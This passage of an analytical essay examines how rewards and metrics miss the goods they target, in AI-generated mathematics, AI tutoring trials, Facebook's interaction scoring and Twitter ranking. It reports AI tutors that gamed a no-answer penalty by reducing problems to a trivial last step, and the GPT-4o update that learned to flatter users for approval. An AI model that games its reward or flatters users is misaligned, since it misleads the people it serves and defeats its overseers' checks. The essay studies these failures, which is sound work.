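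AI proofs have also introduced new ideas. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that its proof introduces a completely new construction. Alpöge credits Claude with important suggestions for combining existing methods into a new one. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers observed in August that the most celebrated results from language models had almost all been counterexamples. He added that models could also prove difficult statements, and the autumn's results support this.

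Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives a bolder reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups already took up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb, and people routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once occupied great scientists. Nobody regrets that anyone can now do it with a satellite receiver.

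The comparison works for people who need a theorem as a sailor needs a position, but less well for mathematicians, who are more like people who love navigating by the stars. His point about undigested theorems is better, but in the past at least a few people understood each part of a long proof and could answer questions about it. Alpöge acknowledges that he presented his argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

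In a reply on the same page, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they criticize their own profession too little. Departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan finds it strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This seems right, and it means a better reward for AI systems would solve only part of the problem.

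### How the laboratories responded

OpenAI responded to the statement by seeking outside advice, which led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Martin Hairer, who had also signed the medallists' statement, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that the group's nine members are unpaid and independent of the AI companies. After a survey that drew over 600 replies, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), in which it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

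The group then sets out what companies should do if they continue. When a mathematician fully understands a result, they should write it up, submit it to a journal and give talks. When nobody does, the company should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, produce a readable paper with a friendly introduction, and supply a Lean proof where possible. It should publish its prompts, its costs and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It should also pay for people to work toward understanding the result, and let independent nonprofits decide how to spend the money.

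OpenAI followed some of this advice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promises to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, and it published figures on attempted problems. But it released only 10 summaries of the model's reasoning for 372 groups of results, and it defends further testing on internal models. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new organization of mathematicians, called the release "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026) and denied that the release advanced mathematics at all. That denial is hard to defend for correct answers to questions that mathematicians had asked for decades, but it is easier to understand as a judgment about 722 papers arriving in one day.

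### Learning from the proofs

Within two days, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, released a draft explaining the methods of the largest of these proofs to colleagues, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Defector reports that Fields medallists are starting to understand the proof. Alpöge had admitted his code was full of garbage, and others soon cut it from 17 million lines to 300,000, or to 76,000 with extreme compression.

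The reward does not measure readability. All three versions of the proof pass, so all three would earn a score of 1, although a person might be able to study one of them and could never read another. Designers could add a bonus for brevity, but the shortest code is seldom the clearest, and a model might learn to compress its proofs until nobody could follow them.

A better addition would reward explanations that people can use. Tao argued in August, in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), that mathematicians need to explain proofs as well as generate and verify them, including what they tried and what failed. As with explanations in science, a company could test whether graduate students who studied a model's explanation did better on related theorems than students who saw only the bare proof. Lean could check the students'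 proofs, which would reduce the work of grading, though it wouldn't give credit to a student who understood the idea but made a mistake in the code.

AGMAI's standard for a paper that a human understands also bears on a dispute over credit. By long custom, people who sign a mathematics paper understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for humans. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Credit is an external good, but the custom also protects something internal to mathematics, because it gives readers someone to ask about the argument. If nobody yet understands a proof, no human can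 be its author in the customary sense.

### A rule about open-ended standards

One proposed design rule, which builds on MacIntyre, divides the work in a practice between AI and people according to the standards of excellence involved. Some standards are either met or not met, such as correct spelling or citation format. Others can be met in countless ways, such as the persuasiveness of an essay or the beauty of a melody. Under the rule, designers may automate work governed by the first kind of standard but should leave the second kind to people, because people exercise practical reasoning when they choose among many good ways to meet a standard.

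The rule works well for Lean itself, since a proof is either valid or not and hardly anyone will miss checking thousands of lines by hand. But finding a proof is open-ended, because a mathematician has to choose definitions, guess at intermediate results and decide when to abandon an approach. The reward for checked proofs uses a fixed standard, validity, to automate this open-ended work. AlphaZero did the same in chess, where the rules define checkmate but leave strategy open. So a designer will conclude that automation is harmless if they consider only the test, but harmful if they consider the work.

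On the second, strict reading, the rule would also have kept Claude from working on the Riemann hypothesis. The rule's author discounts the work of revising an AI system's draft, reasoning that the system has already made the important choices. But to explain Alpöge's proof, Rubinstein has to decide which ideas are central, what order to present them in and what to leave out. Those choices are open-ended too, and Tao and Thurston would count them as a large part of mathematics.

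Some of the trouble comes from the author's reading of internal goods as the psychological rewards of mastering an activity. MacIntyre's idea is broader because it includes the excellence of the work itself. If internal goods were only psychological rewards, a proof would contribute nothing until somebody enjoyed finding or studying it. The rule does direct attention to the good of a certain kind of life, which a score for finished proofs leaves out. The author also proposes a useful test, in which the finished work is hidden and the person has to explain the choices behind it. Alpöge could explain why he steered the search in certain directions, but he said he couldn't yet explain all the arguments.

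A more workable rule would let AI systems do open-ended work but require designers to find out whether people can still learn to do that work and still have reasons to. This rule is harder to apply than a division of tasks, because the answer depends on what students and their supervisors do over several years.

A hobby outside mathematics shows how quickly those reasons can disappear. For years, volunteers have rebuilt the lost or secret source code of old video games by studying the finished programs. In the hobby's strictest form, they write new code, convert it into a program and compare the result with the original, byte by byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this automatic check makes the work well suited to AI agents, which began to finish projects that used to take teams of volunteers years. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site for these hobbyists,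 announced that it was closing. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. The check was still exact, but it had never measured whether the volunteers had a reason to work together.

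## Teaching and the reward for learning

How people learn mathematics largely determines whether they can still do it and still want to. AI companies now offer tutors to students in much of the world, and the designers must decide what these tutors should increase.

In an experiment in Turkey, one practice problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Designers could aim for a correct answer now, and the quickest way to get one is to tell the student that the line is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. They could aim instead for what she can do later without help, such as finding a different parallel line in an exam. Or they could aim for her ability and wish to keep inquiring, which she might show by asking why parallel lines have equal slopes or by trying perpendicular lines that nobody assigned.

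A program can check an answer instantly, but measuring later performance requires waiting and then giving a test. There is no standard measure of a student's wish to inquire, although some researchers have measured parts of it.

### Better practice scores and worse exam scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe the Turkish experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which a leading journal published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 attended four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted toward students' grades.

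The researchers assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had one of two versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a prompt to help the student solve the problem and follow the student's instructions. The researchers prompted GPT Tutor to give small hints and not full solutions. Its prompt also included the correct answer and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. For the parallel line problem, the teachers suggested starting with what the student knew about slopes.

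Students with only books averaged 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised that average by 14 percentage points, a relative gain of 48%, and GPT Tutor raised it by 36 points, or 127%. On the exam, the students with only books averaged 32%. Those who had practiced with GPT Base scored 5 points lower, a relative loss of 17%, and those who had practiced with GPT Tutor did about as well as the students with only books.

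A school that judged the tutors by practice scores would have adopted either one. But GPT Base did harm, and GPT Tutor's large advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Students seem to have copied from GPT Base. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent GPT Base that message, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores. But its faulty logic on a practice problem did not lower their scores on the matching exam problem, though it probably would have if they had studied its reasoning. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, which would make copying more rewarding.

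Students who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results. A tutor that learned from students' ratings could therefore get worse at teaching without anyone complaining.

The experiment's exam came minutes after the practice, so it measured unaided performance but not lasting knowledge. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the teachers' notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

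### A reward for teaching without telling

GPT Tutor's restraint came entirely from its prompt. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small language model to tutor, using a reward designed for teaching.

The tutor practices on a simulated student, which is another language model. They discuss a mathematics problem that the student model can solve on its own between 1% and 60% of the time. After the dialogue, the student model answers the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is its success rate, written r_sol. A third model then judges the whole dialogue, checking whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If every verdict is favorable, the score for pedagogy, r_ped, is 1. A single unfavorable verdict makes it 0. The full reward is:

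r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

where λ is a penalty that the designers choose. A dialogue that passes the judges keeps its success rate as its reward, and one that fails loses λ.

Suppose one tutor states the answer, and the student model then gets 8 out of 8 attempts right. Another tutor offers hints, and the student model gets 5 out of 8. With λ = 0, telling earns 1 and hinting earns 0.625, so training favors telling. With λ = 0.75, telling earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and hinting still earns 0.625. Training favors hinting once λ exceeds 0.375, the difference between the two success rates.

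Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, using a different model to detect leaked answers:

| Tutor | Rise in the student model's success rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
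| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Higher penalties reduced both leaks and success, though unevenly. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 prevented most of the leaks and lowered success by only about 5 points. Tutors with low penalties also got around the rule, for example by reducing a problem to its last step and asking the student for 2 + 3.

A tutor can also withhold too much. When the researchers left the student model's success out of the reward, the tutor seldom leaked answers, but the student's success rate rose by only 7.6 points. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model specialized for teaching, leaked the answer in 0.9% of dialogues and raised success by 4.3 points.

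The larger problem is that r_sol measures only whether the simulated student can answer correctly right after the dialogue. The student answers the same problem it has just discussed, with the dialogue still in front of it, so it doesn't have to remember anything or solve a new problem. Only the penalty pushes the tutor toward teaching, and it is based on the tutor's manner rather than on what the student learned. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that learning is properly measured by a delayed test on new problems, and that they haven't tried their tutors with real students.

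### Google's trials with LearnLM and Gemini

Real pupils did much better with LearnLM than the simulated student did, although human tutors supervised its replies. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools used Eedi, a mathematics website. When a pupil got a question wrong, the site offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. A tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with no more than a trivial edit.

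When pupils retried the same question, 93.0% of those who had chatted with LearnLM succeeded, compared with 91.2% of those who had chatted with a human tutor and 65.4% of those who had only received a hint. On the first question of the next topic, the success rates were much closer, at 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%. The advantage of a human tutor over a hint fell from about 26 points to less than 5. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, since the 95% range runs from −1.4 to 12.4.

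*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, which followed 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes for about two months. Teachers in half the classes built lessons around Guided Learning, the teaching mode of Google's Gemini assistant. Students in those classes worked in pairs, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Gemini 3.0 Pro. An outside organization wrote and ran the tests. The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

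This is probably the best evidence that a teaching mode can help in ordinary schools, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.488. It is also evidence for a whole way of running lessons, in which a teacher set the goals and led a discussion afterward. Students who were already stronger in mathematics gained more.

The conversations changed as well. According to *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI’s Impact on Math Education*, requests aimed at building skills rose from 68% to 90% over the trial, while requests for solutions fell from 10% to 2%. The students may have become more interested in understanding, or they may have discovered that asking for the answer didn't work.

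### What the companies say they are aiming for

The main assistants all introduced learning modes in 2025. Glasp (2026), a note-taking software company, dates Claude's to April, ChatGPT's study mode to July and Gemini's Guided Learning to August. Anthropic presented Claude's as a way to guide students' reasoning instead of supplying answers. Google says Guided Learning should help people build a deep understanding. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company began adding it to every Google Classroom in November 2026.

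OpenAI designed study mode "to help students learn something — not just finish something," as Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) quotes the company. At launch, study mode consisted of written instructions to the model, prepared with teachers and other experts, so it had an objective in prose but no reward signal of its own. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI says it plans to train the behavior into its main models once it learns what works from experience and student feedback. The Turkish students' mistaken impressions are a reason to be careful with that feedback.

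OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which over 300 college students prepared for exams with either study mode or ordinary web resources. Those with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics, but the company found no clear difference between the groups in neuroscience.

OpenAI concluded that exam scores were too narrow a measure. It is developing measures that follow the same students over time, including whether they direct their own studies, persist with hard tasks and plan their work. A study in Estonia is testing these measures with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The company doesn't expect to find a single best thing to optimize, and wants educators to decide the trade-offs. Of the companies' stated aims, this comes closest to the wish to keep inquiring, but measuring students' persistence in a study is still far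 from rewarding a model for it.

### Trials by researchers outside the companies

Independent results are mixed. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 studies that could identify causal effects, 42 of them about tools for students. Using AI to produce work often reduced what students could do later without it. Studying with AI gave better results, though some trials found no benefit over ordinary materials. In some American studies the gains lasted between three days and a week, but none of the research yet shows whether they last much longer.

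*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee who used a mathematics practice website. The researchers gave some students an AI tutor that avoided direct answers. Separately, they required some students to get three questions in a row right before moving on, a common definition of mastery. They tested students a week later.

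The mastery rule raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points in the first exercise, but much of the increase evidently came from students trying more questions. A week later, the rule on its own had produced no clear gain. A designer could easily have used three correct answers in a row as a reward, because they looked like learning.

The AI tutor had nearly the opposite effect. Students who had it attempted fewer questions but needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the tutor scored about 3 points higher a week later on the first exercise they had practiced. That gain is about as large as the benefit of having practiced the exercise at all, but the statistical evidence for it is marginal.

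A trial at the University of Maryland had a worse outcome. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, compared 2,379 undergraduates whose instructors did or did not add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. Students may have used the tutor in place of the readings and discussions. The trial had only 30 instructors, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but such a large fall in participation is hard to dismiss.

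A tutor can also help by choosing what students do next. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a trial with close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students learning to program. All had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Students did better on the final exam if the system kept adjusting the difficulty of their problems than if they worked through a fixed sequence. A reward that scores only the dialogue, like Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues', would not measure how well a tutor chooses problems.

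### Motivation and the way out

A learning mode helps only the students who stay in it. Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT’s Study Mode*, points out that nothing stops a frustrated or bored student from switching to the ordinary assistant, and Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT Study Mode to the test with 7 prompts* notes that starting a new chat is enough. The students in Turkey could not switch, because staff watched the room to make sure they used only the assigned tutor. At home, a student with GPT Tutor could have opened ChatGPT in another window, and the harm that GPT Tutor prevented might have returned.

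A study in Walker and colleagues' review suggests that many students take the shortcut. After ChatGPT's release, users of a mathematics website spent less time on practice problems written in text, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests.

A patient tutor can still drive students away by asking too many questions. The British tutors who supervised LearnLM made 44.3% of their edits to adjust the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and just wanted to leave. A penalty for giving away answers doesn't discourage excessive questioning, and may make it worse.

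*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) cites a study in which 40 to 47% of students left to work alone never opened the AI platform. Educational software has long had this problem, and *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such tools as directed. In Sierra Leone, where teachers led the lessons, 69% of students reached the intended 12 hours, and teachers reported that students rushed to class. Enthusiasm for a new device may fade, but the contrast suggests that teachers do a great deal to keep students working.

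Researchers at Cambridge tested whether a tutor changes how much students like a challenge. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) reports that 149 students aged 16 to 18 tried unfamiliar problems with a human tutor, an AI tutor called Khanmigo Lite or a search engine. Students with the AI tutor said they pushed themselves harder than those with a human tutor. But 19.2% of the AI tutor group felt stressed afterward, compared with 5.8% of those with a human tutor and 32% of those who searched the web. The students then chose further problems from a list that ran from easy to extremely challenging. Their choices depended on how much they already liked a challenge, and the kind of help they had received made no difference. A single session is probably too short to change how much a student likes a challenge, but the choice of problems is a promising measure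 because students don't get a better grade for choosing a hard one.

### Whether a later test reaches the good itself

MacIntyre and the philosopher Joseph Dunne disagreed about whether teaching has internal goods of its own. In a conversation with Dunne published in 2002, MacIntyre denied that teaching is a practice. He saw it as a set of skills that serve other practices, so in his view a mathematics teacher's purpose is to bring students into mathematics. If Dunne was right, designers should also consider what happens to teachers. Three of the five British tutors interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts, but none of the rewards or test scores above measures what tutors learn.

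On MacIntyre's view, the goods to look for are those of the subject, and there is a strong case that a delayed test without AI measures at least one of them. A student who can solve an unfamiliar problem a month later has some of the analytical skill that mathematicians value, and the test requires her to use it. Her correct solution is itself a small piece of mathematics, whereas a citation is only someone else's reaction to a piece of research. The test also makes the easiest form of cheating ineffective, since an answer that the tutor gave away is little help with a new question a month later.

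One objection to using a later exam is that a tutor that optimized the score could still drill students on the kinds of question that usually appear, as many human tutors do. Drilling would have worked well in the Turkish experiment, where each exam problem closely matched one in the practice session. In Tennessee the delayed test had only one question for each type of exercise. The score also doesn't distinguish a student who has mastered parallel lines and never wants to work on them again from one who goes home and tries perpendicular lines.

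The case for the delayed test seems stronger for ability. Drilling is a problem when questions are predictable, but examiners can vary the questions and lengthen the delay, though this costs money. The score should then keep tracking a student's skill under a fair amount of optimization, which practice scores can't do. But it doesn't measure the wish to go on inquiring, and making the exam longer or later won't change that. It also leaves out the good of a certain kind of life, which a student has to find by taking part in the subject.

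It might help to judge AI tools, as Barnard, Fesler and Loeb propose in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by whether they give students more access to experiences such as complex problem-solving, substantive discussion and lasting relationships with teachers. By that standard, the fall in participation at Maryland would count as a loss even if grades had not fallen. Schools could also record what students choose to do when no grade depends on it, such as taking another mathematics course.

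None of this is easy to use as a reward signal. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor held eight dialogues on each of 10,000 problems, and nobody can wait a month after each of 80,000 conversations to see what a student remembers. Delayed tests are more practical as a check on faster rewards. Researchers could give real students tutors trained with penalties of 0.5 and 1.5, test the students a month later, and keep whichever penalty worked better.

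Measures of engagement are much easier to collect, because a company already has the chat records. OpenAI intends to track the frequency, variety and quality of students' exchanges with the model, among other signals. Rewarding a tutor for frequency is risky, because students send fewer messages both when they have learned to work through a problem alone and when they have given up.

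## Friendship and the metrics of social products

Social networks and chatbots collect the same kinds of records as AI tutors, and two companies have used these records to judge how well a product serves people's personal lives. Facebook scored comments and reactions as a measure of human connection. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' approval while many of them were asking it for personal advice.

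Both cases bear on friendship, which MacIntyre treats as a practice. He follows Aristotle in thinking that friends, in the primary sense, pursue certain goods together. He imagines four such friends, A, B, C and D. D dies in obscure circumstances, and A finds out how. A tells B the truth but lies to C, who later discovers the lie. Even if A lied to spare C pain, MacIntyre thinks A can't claim to be the same kind of friend to both B and C, because the lie has put their allegiance to common goods in question.

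Before discovering the lie, C might rate the friendship very highly, perhaps higher than B does after hearing something painful. A lie can therefore raise one friend's approval of the friendship while damaging it.

### How Facebook scored an interaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed, the personalized list of posts each user sees, to favor "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen people's bonds and improve their well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and Zuckerberg expected them to spend less time on the site after the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reports that Facebook also made the change because comments,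 likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually leave.

In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz gives the scale from an internal note. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry," was worth 5, as was a reshare with no added text. A comment with at least five or so different words was worth 30, as was a substantial message or reshare. Facebook then multiplied the total according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

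Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 40 likes and two long comments from close friends, whose interactions count in full, so it scores 40 + 2 × 30 = 100. An insulting post about politics gets 5 angry reactions and 20 long comments, all from strangers, and scores (5 × 5 + 20 × 30) × 0.3 = 187.5. The formula did not account for what a comment meant, so "you should be ashamed of yourself" could earn 30 points, while "congratulations!" was too short to earn them.

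Facebook researched the weights, though it had little more than a month to do so. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers for closeness. It also ran experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. A weight based partly on these predictions reflects how much a comment encourages someone to keep posting, which may have little to do with how much the comment means to them.

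Many of the people surveyed placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A substantial reshare still counted for as much as a comment. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys did not appear to cover the content of posts or comments.

### What the points rewarded

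The change worked for the business. Comments fell more slowly, and in most tests more people used Facebook each day. It also partly had the effect Zuckerberg had described, since users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the extra weight on comments and reshares outweighed those benefits. In Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had become worse.

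That fall Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a stake in the complaint because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers. But a Facebook researcher who looked into it in November found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, and not just for BuzzFeed but far more widely.

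Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, "but ultimately 'you use what works.'" These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm. If the accounts are accurate, they describe bad incentives more than value capture, since the parties disliked what they were doing.

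Facebook's spokespeople replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed, and that MSI was no "sea change," because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* gives the second point some support, since it dates the fivefold weight for reactions to 2017. MSI may have mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

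Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including a reduction in "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing the boost for civic and health information limited the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to tests, but Anna Stepanov, a Facebook employee, recorded his condition in a memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

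At that point the company was using the metric to judge a proposal to fix that same metric. A change that stopped people from arguing with strangers would almost inevitably lower MSI, because those arguments added to the score.

Facebook did make smaller repairs. It had already cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced a cut to zero. Employees choosing between zero and half a point had asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. The company also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Other faults were harder to fix with one worldwide table of points. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of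 engineering, told The Wall Street Journal that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement measures had outweighed the benefits.

### How Meta ranks posts now

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still uses a version of the idea. In its public explanation of the ranking, Meta says it combines more than 100 prediction models. One of the most used models estimates how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post, through some mixture of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing and spending time on it. Another draws on surveys asking people whether a post was "worth your time," but it is not among the most used. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a simple model first picks about 500 posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and the system then sorts them by a relevance score.

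Users have more direct control than they did in 2018. They can choose to see the newest posts first, or press "Show less," which lowers the score of similar posts for a while. In October 2026, Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that people could describe what they want in ordinary language and see their recommendations change at once. Someone could presumably ask for more news from old friends and fewer arguments, though Meta would still combine that request with what it has inferred from past behavior.

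The larger change is that posts from friends have become a minor part of the feed. In an antitrust case that Meta won, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers. Meta supplied these figures, which helped its argument that it competes with TikTok, but the court heard both sides' experts before accepting them. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* predicts which posts from accounts a user doesn't follow the user is most likely to be interested in or engage with.

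MSI probably didn't cause this shift. The court attributes it to several developments, including smartphones, faster mobile data and group chats, which let people keep up with a few close friends instead of addressing a thousand acquaintances. Much of the contact Zuckerberg wanted to encourage has therefore moved into private messages. Ranking public posts can do little to encourage it there, although people do send each other videos they found in the feed.

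### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's internal surveys suggested that users engaged with posts they didn't value. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) independently tested whether the same was true on Twitter, now X. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and lingering on a post for two minutes.

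In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of them. They also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. The comparison with the newest posts matters because someone who chooses to follow angry accounts may want an angry feed.

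Overall, participants valued the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they valued its choices 0.18 standard deviations less. The political posts it chose were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. They also expressed more hostility to the other side and left readers with a lower opinion of their opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

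Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. Each participant had rated about twenty posts (1 for yes, 0 for indifference, −1 for no), and the researchers kept the ten rated highest. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's.

The feed based on people's stated preferences was calmer, but it also favored their own political side. Nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became less common, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers found that they could avoid much of this bias by breaking ties between equally rated posts in favor of the less hostile one. They also had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked, so there may have been few polite posts from opponents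 to choose.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026) helps explain why engagement diverges from stated values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted among those accounts' posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The algorithm slightly demoted posts expressing caring and dependability, which most people would want in a friend.

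The participants' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, apparently because people often reply to object. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which is close to Facebook's ratio of 30 to 1 for a long comment. Both companies treated the effort of writing as a sign of value, but people make that effort for enemies as well as friends. Epstein and colleagues haven't yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch between participants' values and the algorithm's choices. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study, Republicans' values slightly matched the algorithm's choices.

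### The GPT-4o update

Joe Edelman, who coined "time well spent" as a standard for online services, argues on The Jim Rutt Show's *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment* that clicks and thumbs are the same shallow kind of data, because neither records a person's reasons. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer does seem more like a stated preference than like an angry reply, since the user is deliberately judging the answer, but the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users supports Edelman's view.

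OpenAI believes that the primary reward signal in GPT-4o's training had been holding flattery in check. The update added users' ratings and changed the model's memory and training data, and together these changes weakened the primary signal's influence. Training can come to favor flattery this way even if no one removes a safeguard. Suppose the older signals score an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, flattery gains only 0.15 from them and training still favors honesty. At a weight of 0.5, flattery gains 0.25 and training favors flattery.

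The checks before release did not correct this. None of them tested for sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The trial with a small number of users relied on the same sort of approval that the company had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well in it.

The only dissent came from expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI now says that trusting favorable user numbers over the vague doubts of a few experienced people "was the wrong call." It changed the model's written instructions overnight to limit the harm, then restored the previous version.

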